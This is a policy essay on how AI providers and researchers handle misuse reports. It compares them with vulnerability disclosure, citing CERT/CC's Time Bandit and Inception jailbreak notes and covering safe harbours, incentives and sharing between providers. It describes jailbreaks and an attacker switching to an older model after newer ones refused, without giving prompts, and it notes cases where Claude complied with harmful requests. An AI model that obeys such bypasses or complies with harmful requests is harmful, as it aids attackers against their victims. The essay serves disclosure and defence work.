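Public dates still put upper limits on some response times. Microsoft began the SesameOp investigation in July 2025 and published in November, so OpenAI disabled the account within about five months of the earliest day Microsoft could have reported it, and may have done so within an hour. In the Mexican case, the providers had banned the accounts by February 25, at most 12 weeks or so after the campaign began. If Gambit first wrote to them after February 20, they took no more than five days. Not even a rough limit can be set for the 14 companies, because it isn't public whether anyone closed an account.

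The order of events is sometimes clearer than the time between them. In both customer cases where the provider's response is public, the provider had closed the accounts by the time that response became known. Gambit and Microsoft apparently gave the providers a chance to act before the attackers could read about the investigation. But two cases are too few to show that researchers usually do this, and in both the provider cooperated and had something to announce that reflected well on it. If a provider ignores a report, the public may never hear about it unless the researcher complains.

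Public information about when victims were notified is more precise when the provider's own models were responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI published the exact days they sent notices in July, while none of the cases of customer misuse has a public date for a warning to a victim. Victims of customer misuse did not necessarily wait longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to describe their response in detail when explaining their own failures, whereas in the Mexican case they gave reporters only short statements about someone else's attack. The agencies in that case could have received a warning the day after Gambit found the logs, or they could have first read about the attack in the news.

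## How far do the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities carry over?

Researchers who report software vulnerabilities often publish the dates that are missing from cases of customer misuse. For example, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Windows on October 5, 2026, and Microsoft fixed it eight days later. Both dates are on Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, which also shows which fixes are late. In early November, six vulnerabilities were past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

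The list is part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), a practice the security industry has developed over about 30 years. CVD assumes that the problem is in a product and its maker can repair it. In a misuse case, the problem is a customer, and the product may be working as intended. Some of CVD's rules help in such cases, but others would slow the response or warn the attacker.

### How coordinated disclosure works

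Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a hospital scheduling program that lets strangers read patients' appointments. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the program. The vendor acknowledges the report, validates it, usually by reproducing the bug on its own machines, and writes a fix. Both sides keep the details secret, or "under embargo", until hospitals can install the fix. The bug also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that a hospital's IT staff can tell whether a warning and a patch concern the same bug. Finally, the vendor, the researcher or both publish a description.

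A researcher who can't reach the vendor, or whose discovery affects several vendors, can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and contact the vendor. They usually share a draft of the public notice with the vendor and the researcher one to two weeks before publication, but CERT/CC has the final say over what it publishes. It can issue the CVE number if no affected vendor can or will.

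Coordinators and researchers disagree about who should know about a vulnerability during the embargo. CERT/CC may tell outside experts, vendors whose products aren't vulnerable, and critical infrastructure operators it thinks are at risk. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen this increase the risk of leaks and slow fixes.

### The deadlines

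CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication for 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC tells researchers that it counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it publishes the details, under rules last updated in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a fix is available to users on day 40, for example, the team gives them 30 days to install it and publishes on day 70. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the vendor has committed to releasing one within the next 14 days, in which case the details come out by day 120. When attackers are already using a vulnerability, the vendor has only seven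 days. The security firm VulnCheck normally allows 120 days, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also cuts this to seven if the firm finds that someone is exploiting the vulnerability.

Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 vulnerabilities within Project Zero's 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. The threat of publication seems to work well, partly because a vendor can always avoid it by releasing a fix.

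In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing that it had reported a vulnerability within about a week of sending the report to the vendor. The announcement includes the product and the deadline but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix for a component, such as a chip's driver, protects nobody until other companies have built it into their products and users have installed the update. The early announcement is meant to help those companies prepare.

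### What changes when the report is about a customer

The table shows how far each step of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) carries over to misuse reports. Safeguard bypasses are in the middle because they share features with both software vulnerabilities and misuse.

| Step | Software vulnerability | Safeguard bypass | Misuse report | For misuse, the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | To the vendor | To every provider whose model it works on | To the provider whose model the attacker used | Survives |
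| Acknowledgement | Vendor confirms receipt | Provider confirms receipt | Provider confirms receipt | Survives |
| Validation | Reproduce the bug | Repeat the prompt, probably many times | Match the evidence to an account | Changes |
| Fix | Release a patch | Retrain the model or add filters | Close accounts and cancel keys | Fails |
| Embargo | Until users can install the patch | Until providers have made the bypass much less reliable | Until the provider has saved the evidence and closed the accounts | Changes |
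| Public identifier | CVE number | Often only a coordinator's case number | No shared system | Changes |
| Coordinator | Contacts vendors and sets the date | Contacts providers and sets the date | Finds the right provider and edits the evidence | Changes |
| Publication | Details and advice to install the patch | A description without working prompts | Indicators and methods, without victims' data | Survives |

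An acknowledgement with a date and a case number would reveal nothing about the customer and would supply the date missing from nearly every public misuse case.

Validation is more urgent for misuse reports than for software vulnerabilities. A vendor can reproduce a bug years later on an old copy of the program, but a provider needs records that it may soon delete. OpenAI usually keeps its API logs for no more than 30 days, so the prompts could be gone if its staff left a misuse report until the end of a 45-day deadline. A provider that receives a plausible report therefore has to save the relevant records first, which CVD doesn't require.

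Closing an account is quicker than writing a patch, but it achieves less. A patch protects everyone who installs it from any attacker who knows about the bug, while closing an account only stops someone from using that account. The operator of the life scientists' platform, for example, returned within days of Anthropic's ban, and other attackers can switch to another model. The provider can cancel stolen keys, look for linked accounts and watch for the actor's return, but it can't declare the problem fixed as a software vendor can.

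In an ordinary embargo, the researcher and the vendor hope that attackers haven't found the bug yet. In a misuse case the attacker is already using the model, so the nearest equivalent is the seven-day rule for vulnerabilities under attack. Even a week can be too long, since one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole from dozens of organisations in under two days. But closing the first account immediately could warn an attacker who has five more. A provider might reasonably spend an hour or two looking for the others, but if it left the accounts open for several weeks it would be knowingly serving an attacker.

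The threat of publication is also less useful. If a software vendor misses its deadline, publication at least lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty program. Publishing everything about a misuse case while the account is still open would mostly help the attacker escape. A researcher could instead copy Project Zero's early announcements and publish only the provider's name and the date of the report. That would put some pressure on the provider without revealing which attacker the report was about, though an attacker who already knew the researcher was investigating a particular victim could work it out.

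Victims shouldn't have to wait for the provider to finish its response before they hear about the misuse. Keeping a software flaw secret can be in users' interest, because they may be unable to do much until the patch arrives. But a company with an intruder in its network can change its passwords and disconnect machines as soon as somebody tells it. The researcher may need to phone the company, since the intruder could be reading its email.

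After a software vendor releases a patch, the researcher can install it and try the attack again. Project Zero has found several times that a first patch was incomplete or created a new vulnerability. Microsoft couldn't make the same check in the SesameOp case. It could have watched whether the malware still received commands, but it had to rely on OpenAI's review to learn what else the account had done. Testing whether a stolen API key still works isn't a good alternative, because it means using someone else's account.

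A researcher can often demonstrate a vulnerability with a test account and invented data, but the logs in a misuse case may contain stolen files, a working key and the name of an innocent customer. If CERT/CC shared such logs as widely as it shares some vulnerability reports, it could expose the victims again. A coordinator could still work out which providers to contact, but it would have to edit the evidence so that each provider received only what it needed.

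A shared numbering system could also help, as long as the numbers referred to cases and not to actors. A CVE number refers to a bug that is the same whoever studies it, but attributing activity to an actor is often a judgement that analysts later revise. If new evidence showed, for instance, that GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard were separate groups, a case number would still be valid.

### Time Bandit and Inception

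CVD suits safeguard bypasses better, because a provider can reproduce a bypass and try to repair the model. Two cases that CERT/CC handled in 2025 show that the process can work and where it gets difficult.

In November 2024 the researcher David Kuszmar found a bypass in ChatGPT that became known as Time Bandit. SC Media, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that he tried and failed to contact OpenAI directly. According to heise online's article *ChatGPT*, which cites the same site, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a company that manages bug bounties, and US government agencies showed no interest. OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks, so Bugcrowd was probably the wrong place for his report. He eventually took it to CERT/CC.

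CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16 and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025), 45 days later, on January 30. CERT/CC staff had reproduced the bypass several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it. OpenAI had mitigated the problem before publication, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing it. The note doesn't give the date of the mitigation or any measure of how well it worked. OpenAI might have responded without a coordinator if Kuszmar's first message had reached the right team, so the case supports having a clear contact address as much as it supports CERT/CC's procedure.

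The other case involved more companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one bypass from Kuszmar, called Inception, and another from Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight companies' services and Liddle's on seven, with almost identical wording on each service. CERT/CC rated the bypasses low in severity on their own but was more concerned that so many systems shared the same weakness.

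CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five had 50 days to respond, while X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the note doesn't list a notice to Microsoft. A single publication date makes sense when one prompt works on every company's service, because once any company describes the bypass, attackers can try it on the others. But it gives a company notified late less time to respond.

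According to the note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but the only statement it prints is DeepSeek's. DeepSeek considered the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. CERT/CC then listed the company as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though the same note names DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked. A reader who saw only that status might think DeepSeek's model had resisted the bypass, when the company had instead disputed that the bypass counted as a vulnerability. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors differ greatly in whether and how they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI.

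Publishing the details of a bypass that still works is also riskier than publishing those of an unfixed software bug. Project Zero argues that disclosing a few unfixed bugs hardly helps attackers, since each bug is usually only one part of an attack and turning it into a reliable tool takes a lot of skilled work. But it also says that some attackers wait for published bugs that need little extra work. A bypass can be this easy to use, because anyone with the prompt can paste it into a chat. A public note can name the affected models and describe the possible harm without including the prompt, which the provider needs but most readers don't.

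### British guidance on bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, considers how to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The paper covers both paid bounties and unpaid reporting programmes. According to Professional Security, its advice draws on the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

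Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the main recommendations. A provider should define what counts as a successful bypass and deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique numbers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. A misuse report would also benefit from a unique number, but it may contain nothing to reproduce.

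The two agencies warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. A provider also needs good basic security, or it may mishandle the bypasses people report to it. Much of this is ordinary advice for software companies. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* already tells organisations to have a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can help. Kuszmar seems to have lacked such a contact.

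The guidance leaves the harder questions to further research. One is how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a customer will use the model. A bypass that produces insults might be a nuisance in a general chatbot but much more serious in an app for children. The others are how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several of them, and how public such programmes should be.

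### Disclosing flaws that aren't vulnerabilities

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a process that could handle disputes like DeepSeek's. MITRE, which runs CVE, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that is unfair to one group may have none of these effects, yet the people it rejects have good reason to want it fixed. Cattell and colleagues would therefore let people report any "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

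The provider would have to state that intent and scope in a model card, a public document about what a model is for and where it fails. Someone reporting a flaw would submit example inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The provider would check whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour breaks a promise in the card. If it rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel.

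The panel matters because the provider may be the only one with enough data to settle the dispute. Suppose a researcher sends 20 examples of a hiring model rejecting women, but the provider says they are unrepresentative. The panel could examine the provider's confidential results on thousands of applicants without giving them to the researcher. Ordinary disclosure can also allow an appeal, but Cattell and colleagues want the panel to judge models against their own model cards instead of one universal definition of a flaw.

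They also point out that users expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email isn't necessarily flawed, and even thousands of missed emails might fall within its normal error rate. A report is much more useful if it describes an easy way past the filter. By the same reasoning, a report of a bypass that works reliably would be more useful than a report of one alarming answer that nobody can repeat.

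One weakness of the proposal is that providers write the cards. They can use the scope section to exclude known problems that they have no intention or ability to solve within a year, so a company could list jailbreaks there and reject every report about them. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule. If enough people use a general-purpose model for something, flaws in that use become reportable even if the provider never planned for it. They don't specify how many users are enough.

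Flaw disclosure would help little with most misuse reports, such as one about the French advertising agency, because the model was working as intended. But if a researcher doubted that a provider had closed the right accounts, an independent panel bound by confidentiality could check the records and say whether the provider had.

### Flaws that nobody can fully fix

Critics of applying coordinated vulnerability disclosure to models argue that a deadline for a fix means little if no complete fix exists. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often fix the flaw only partly, while adding significant expense or making the system perform worse.

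A partial fix can look more effective than it is. Suppose a bypass works in 80 of 100 attempts, and new filters reduce this to 3. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The fix would stop most casual users. It would also help against the determined attacker if the provider noticed the failed attempts and closed the account, which is possible with a hosted model but not with a copy on the attacker's own computer.

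It is also difficult to decide what a fix should achieve. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, point out that a security vulnerability exists from the moment someone writes the faulty code, whereas ideas about harmful output vary between societies and change over time. An answer that seemed acceptable at a model's release might become a safety problem two years later. They recommend separate but coordinated processes for security and safety, since one attack can involve both.

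The objection is strongest against a deadline for a perfect repair, which CVD doesn't really impose. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even without a patch, and *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes advice on mitigating what a vendor cannot fix. If a vendor refuses to repair a bug, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. For a bypass, the provider could have a deadline to explain what it has changed and how often the bypass still works. It might need to keep the exact prompt secret for longer.

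Cattell and colleagues add that testing should continue after the deadline. They would keep the examples from each accepted report and run them again on later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next. Users would learn more from these results than from a single announcement that the provider had "mitigated" the problem. But the results could mislead users if the provider had trained the model to handle only those examples, so the tests would need new variations.

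### Is abuse reporting a better model?

For the first few hours of a misuse case, abuse reporting is a closer model than coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). Web hosts and internet providers have long taken abuse reports about their customers. Someone who finds a fake bank page sends its address to the company hosting it, which can look at the page and take it down the same day without anyone having to write a patch. The customer may be innocent, because criminals often put phishing pages on hacked websites. The host then has to warn the site's owner, much as an AI provider has to warn the owner of a stolen key.

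Botnets are networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. If one host shuts down one of the criminal's servers, the criminal may move the network to another host, so investigators sometimes get several companies to act at the same time. They may also redirect the hijacked computers to their own server, which lets them count and warn the victims. OpenAI might have been able to do something similar with the labelled storage areas in the SesameOp account.

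Abuse reporting has serious weaknesses, though. A criminal whose phishing page is taken down may have another online within hours. Some hosts are slow to read complaints, and a few attract criminal customers by promising to ignore complaints. A large host may get too many automated complaints for its staff to examine each one, and a dishonest competitor can send false ones. People who report abuse often get only an automatic reply. They also have no standard deadline like CERT/CC's, so a host that does nothing may face no public criticism.

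AI providers have an extra difficulty because the evidence is private. A host can judge most phishing pages by looking at them, and the person who complained can reload the page to see whether it has gone. An AI provider may have to read weeks of a customer's prompts to decide whether the customer is an attacker or a hired tester, and it can't promise to do this as quickly as a host removes a fake bank page. But if someone sends it a working API key found in malware, it can cancel the key before investigating. If the key was stolen, its owner's software would stop working until the owner replaced the key, which they would have to do anyway.

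## What does each side gain and risk by reporting?

A security firm that finds an attacker's API key usually has no duty to report it to the provider, and the provider usually has no duty to tell the firm how it responded. Each decides whether to share information based largely on what it expects to gain or lose.

### Why researchers publish

Security firms investigate attackers partly to win customers. An article about a striking attack shows the firm's skill, brings it press coverage and often describes the problem its product is meant to solve. Whoever publishes first gets most of the attention.

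Gambit Security's work on the Mexican breach shows how closely research and business can be connected. Gambit Security (2026) described the attack in the same press release that announced its $61 million in funding. The company sells software that checks whether a business could recover from a cyberattack, and it argues in the release that organisations should focus on withstanding and recovering from attacks. News coverage also combined the two stories. For example, Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* mentions the funding when it introduces one of the company's executives.

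Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they had banned accounts, so none of this makes the findings doubtful. But a firm with a launch date has a reason to publish that day even if the investigation would benefit from another week. In the release, Gambit counts nine affected government bodies in one place and ten in another, and it blames one person, though elsewhere it has blamed a small group. These differences may only mean that the investigation was still going on.

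A researcher who reports an attacker privately usually earns nothing for it. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI's security bounty program paid up to $20,000 for a vulnerability and credited the first person to report a unique one that led to a change in code or configuration. Closing a criminal's account changes neither, so someone who spends a month tracing the criminal and privately hands over the evidence might get no money and no public thanks. A large security firm can treat that month's work as an advertising expense if it publishes later, but an academic or a volunteer has a harder time funding it.

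### What early notice can cost

Suppose a firm needs three weeks to work through an attacker's logs. If it sends the provider the API key on the first day, the provider can read the account's prompts that afternoon. The provider might then publish before the firm does, with details the firm never had.

The bounty rules give researchers little assurance that they can publish first. Anthropic asks them not to disclose a vulnerability without its written permission. It promises to credit them, with their permission, in anything it publishes, but it doesn't promise to wait for their article. OpenAI's 2024 rules also require confidentiality, though the company aims to authorise publication within 90 days. These rules cover vulnerabilities, so a firm with evidence of misuse by a customer has to negotiate its own arrangement, which is easier for a company of Microsoft's size than for a startup.

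Early notice can also alert the attacker. If the provider closes the account at once, the attacker may wipe a server that the firm is still studying, along with the only list of victims. A firm can ask the provider to wait a few hours, but the attacks continue in the meantime.

Publishing during an attack can also alert the attacker. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that was still running when Gambit published its findings in September. Gambit had recovered the attacker's staging server, which held at least 600,000 unexpired card details from two companies. The attacker had also put card-stealing code on five companies' websites. By publishing, Gambit revealed that somebody had the server, but it also let retailers look for the code while it was still stealing cards. Gambit had already contacted many of the affected organisations,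 but it believed the campaign was larger than it could document, so private warnings alone would probably have missed some victims.

Researchers also depend on providers for access to models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about people who test models, describes researchers who fear losing their accounts or their chances of a job at an AI company. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI picks its outside testers through an application process and decides which of them to use. Anthropic requires people who join its jailbreak bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Misuse investigators don't need to join these programmes, but they may well want a provider's help with future cases, which gives them a reason not to embarrass it.

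### Why providers act, and why they keep quiet

Providers gain from reports that help them stop harm, and can also gain from telling the public about it. Forrester points out that distrust keeps many businesses from adopting AI, and that by voluntarily reporting abuse, a company can show policymakers that it regulates itself. Publishing also pressures competitors to do the same. A threat report may advertise the model too, because customers could reasonably conclude that a model able to run a hacking campaign can handle their programming work.

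The same case can also embarrass the provider. In the campaign against retailers, the attacker instructed an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 after newer models had refused the requests. The refusals are good publicity for the newer models' safeguards, but the case also shows that Anthropic was still offering an older model that would comply.

A misuse report can also create legal trouble for the provider. If it receives a warning on May 1 and the attacker robs another company on May 20, the provider can hardly argue that it didn't know. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim many warranties, but the robbed company may never have agreed to those terms. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the provider not invite reports. That wouldn't necessarily protect the provider, because the researcher could still show that they had tried to warn it.

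Customers' privacy also gives the provider a reason not to investigate a report. A bank that uses a hosted model for confidential work won't want the provider's staff reading its prompts whenever a stranger accuses it of misuse. If the provider reads them and finds nothing wrong, it has annoyed a good customer for no benefit.

Providers also have to spend staff time sorting reports. Anthropic warns bounty researchers that it may close false or purely theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. AI makes it just as easy to write plausible accusations against customers. If a provider received 1,000 misuse reports a month, spent an hour on each and found 20 real attackers, each attacker would take 50 hours of staff time to find. Reports with an API key or an exact prompt and time would be much quicker to check, so the provider has a good reason to ask for that evidence.

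Providers also want to keep their detection methods secret. If Anthropic told a researcher that it had already banned an account because of a pattern in the timing of its requests, and the researcher published this, other attackers could change their timing. Even replying "we already knew" reveals that the filters work against that sort of attacker. A vague reply is safest, but a researcher who gets one might reasonably think that nobody had read the report, and go to the press.

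### Legal risks for investigators

An investigator who finds an API key in malware from a client's system and sends it to the provider runs little legal risk. The risk grows if the investigation involves someone else's model account, computer or data.

Many providers' terms of service prohibit reverse engineering and automated data collection. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of such terms can deter researchers from looking for serious vulnerabilities. An investigator of misuse might want to paste an attacker's prompts into a model to see what code it returns. A filter would not be able to distinguish this from the original attack. The investigator is more likely to lose the account than to be sued, but losing it could still hurt a small firm that relies on the model.

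Opening an attacker's server is riskier because computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbid unauthorised access. Reading a folder that the server shows to any visitor is easier to defend than logging in with a password found in malware. An attacker is unlikely to sue over either, but the server might belong to an innocent company that the attacker has hacked. OALABS, the group that studied the attacks on 14 companies, avoided much of this risk because the server's owner gave it a copy of the attacker's folder.

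In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or bind other countries' prosecutors. It also may not cover an investigator's work. HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. An investigator who opens a criminal's server is normally trying to find the criminal and the victims, not to make the server more secure.

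A firm that copies 600,000 card records as evidence holds stolen personal data, which it has to protect and may have a legal duty to delete or report. The provider rarely needs the card records, so the firm can usually send it the key, the prompts and the times, and tell the affected companies separately. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, even for someone investigating a crime, so an investigator who finds them should contact the police or an authorised hotline and not copy them or attach them to a misuse report.

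### Whom safe harbours protect

Companies can remove some of the legal risk by offering researchers a safe harbour. The table shows what four sets of terms cover.

| Terms | Protected work | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | Looking for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith; jailbreaks are out of scope |
| OpenAI's security bounty, 2024 | Looking for vulnerabilities; research on model safety that follows the rules | Researchers may use only their own accounts and must delete other people's data |
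| HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor | Testing ordinary software, websites and APIs | On by default for new programmes, but a company can opt out |
| HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor | Testing a model's behaviour, including safeguard bypasses | Each company has to opt in |

OpenAI's terms probably apply beyond its security bounty, because SecurityWeek reports that the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions. Anthropic's older disclosure policy was narrower than OpenAI's. It excluded adversarial testing of models and any other company's system, even one under an Anthropic web address.

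All four are written to protect people who test a company's systems or models, not people who investigate attackers. Some of their conditions would hinder an investigator. For example, OpenAI tells researchers who come across other people's data to stop, report it and delete every copy. This is sensible for a tester, but an investigator who did the same with an attacker's logs would destroy the evidence.

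A provider also can't give permission on behalf of others. Anthropic can promise not to sue a researcher, but it can't authorise them to access a server that an attacker rented from a web host. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt HackerOne's AI terms agree to support researchers if a third party takes action over authorised research. That promise is unlikely to help someone who accessed the attacker's server without authorisation.

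The AI terms could still help with one part of a misuse investigation, checking whether an attacker's jailbreak still works, because that would be a test of the model like any other. But HackerOne (2026) only introduced these terms in January, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has adopted them. The field for them is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules. The Gold Standard field is also blank, although Anthropic's closed disclosure programme had adopted that standard, so a blank field may not mean that the company refused.

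HackerOne advises that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that both sides should look to common practice if they disagree. Anthropic reserves the decision for itself, so even a careful tester faces some uncertainty about how their work will be judged.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation of its models. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then called on providers to accept reports of many kinds of flaws and to protect the people who report them. If every provider did this, testers would be much safer, but investigators of misuse would gain little. A provider could help investigators by promising not to sue or ban anyone who sends it evidence about a customer in good faith. The promise wouldn't make it legal to break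 into a server, but it would protect people who obtained their evidence lawfully and are worried about the provider's reaction.

### Does the threat of publication speed companies up?

A researcher whom a provider ignores can threaten to publish. Evidence from software suggests that this kind of pressure works, though at a cost.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated that publishing a vulnerability made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 4% chance each week of patching a still-unpatched bug, publication would raise that to about 10% and cut the typical wait from around 17 weeks to around 7. But this is the effect of actual publication, which alerts attackers to the bug and creates an emergency for the vendor.

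McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, tested whether the threat of publication alone was enough to make vendors patch sooner. They studied the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors. On August 4, 2010, it announced that it would give vendors six months before publishing a vulnerability. McQueen and colleagues compared 56 vulnerabilities reported some months before the announcement with 81 reported just after it. The share that went more than six months without a patch or publication fell from 51.8% to 25.9%, and the median time to either fell from 190 days to 118.

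The deadline also meant that more vulnerabilities became public without a patch, 12 of the 81 compared with 1 of the 56. It may not be the only reason fixes came faster, because Google and the security firm Rapid7 announced their own deadlines that year, which also put pressure on vendors.

Later figures from Project Zero are consistent with a lasting effect. Willis (2020) reports that vendors fixed 97.7% of the team's 2019 findings within the deadline. Schoen (2022) reports that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Willis and Schoen both work for the team that sets the deadlines, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons, such as more frequent updates.

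Vendors don't always meet deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. The Zero Day Initiative now gives them 120 days, but *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, found that fixes took a median of 148 days in the most recent figures. These figures cover only 28 fixes over six weeks, so they may not be typical.

How far this applies to misuse depends on why the provider is slow. If nobody has read the report, a threat to publish will probably get someone to read it. The effect could be larger than in software, because closing an account is quicker than writing a patch. But if the provider can't match the evidence to an account because it has deleted the prompts, pressure won't bring them back. It might instead push the provider into banning whoever looks most suspicious, who could be a hired tester or someone whose key was stolen.

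Pressure also works better when outsiders can check the result, as they can with a patch but not with a ban. A provider that wants to end the bad press could ban one account, announce that it had acted, and leave five others open.

The figure of two and a half times shouldn't be applied to account closures, because it comes from companies that had to build a fix after publication had already put their own users at risk. The broader lesson, that companies deal with problems sooner when outsiders can see the delay, probably holds for closures too.

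A researcher can publicize a provider's delay without publishing the evidence. Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, gives some idea of how well this might work, because the public learns that a contestant broke into a product while the details stay private. McQueen and colleagues looked at 15 vulnerabilities from the contests of 2007 to 2010. Vendors had fixed ten within 83 days, but the other five were still unpatched after at least 310 days. This kind of publicity seems to get many companies to act, but not all, though 15 cases is a small sample. Researchers could also wait until the provider has closed the accounts and then publish how long it took. By then the information can't warn that attacker, and the provider knows its next delay may become public too.

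### Are providers' reports a public service or marketing?

Anthropic says it publishes threat reports because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Critics of its November 2025 report, which lacked indicators of compromise, suspected it was marketing. Forrester considers such reports both a public service and marketing.

Providers' reports can be seen as a public service because nobody else can see the prompts. Without them, a bank's security team would know much less about how attackers use models, and Forrester argues that the team can use the cases to test its defences and justify its budget. Providers also risk headlines about criminals using their products, which they could avoid by staying silent. But the reports can also be seen as marketing, because the provider chooses the cases, writes the story and holds the evidence, and it usually appears as the company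 that caught the attacker. Even a response to someone else's discovery can promote a product, as when Anthropic's statement about the Mexican breach mentioned the safeguards in its latest model.

It is hard to tell whether a provider publishes its successes to protect the public or to sell subscriptions, because many facts fit both motives. Dates would be more informative. If a provider regularly warned victims and sent indicators to other defenders weeks before it published, it would be doing useful work that brought no publicity at the time. The marketing explanation would look stronger if victims first learned of the attack from the report. Publication dates over several years would also show whether reports tend to appear just before new models, funding rounds or votes on AI laws.

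It would help to know whether a provider publishes bad news about itself. Anthropic has published cases in which Claude complied with harmful requests, but a harder test would be whether it published a case in which an outsider warned the company and it failed to act for a month. A provider that published such cases, and reported the same kinds of totals each year even when they got worse, would give up much of the control over content that makes a report good marketing.

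The same tests apply to security firms. If Gambit published the date it first warned each Mexican agency, readers could see whether the warnings came before the press release.

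## How do providers share findings with one another and with governments?

An attacker banned by one provider can move to another, so providers have good reason to share what they find. They publish some findings and share others privately, either directly with one another or through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They also share findings with governments, mostly by choice, although several new laws require them to report the most serious incidents.

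### Following an actor to another provider

In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. The following year Anthropic published a report exposing an influence operation on its own platform, and OpenAI used the report to connect that operation to the actor behind A2Z. OpenAI cites this as a striking example of how actors move between models.

The connection suggests that OpenAI's ban did not stop the actor. The actor may have turned to Claude because of the ban or may have used both models all along. OpenAI doesn't say which details matched, or whether it found any new ChatGPT accounts as a result. If the actor switched, a private warning in 2024 might have helped Anthropic find the operation sooner.

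A warning from one provider to another has to include something the actor will bring to the next service. Anthropic can't use OpenAI's internal account number. An email address or web domain might match, but the actor can easily replace either. Working habits are harder to change. For example, someone who has spent weeks refining a page of instructions for ChatGPT will probably paste it into Claude, where Anthropic could search for it.

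Publishing a finding also lets people outside the AI industry correct it. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the operation's rating to Category Two.

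Attackers can also read these reports. VIGINUM observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI had written about the group. A provider that had relied on those images to recognise the group would have lost one way to identify it. Sharing findings privately avoids this problem, but people outside the exchange can't check the findings for mistakes.

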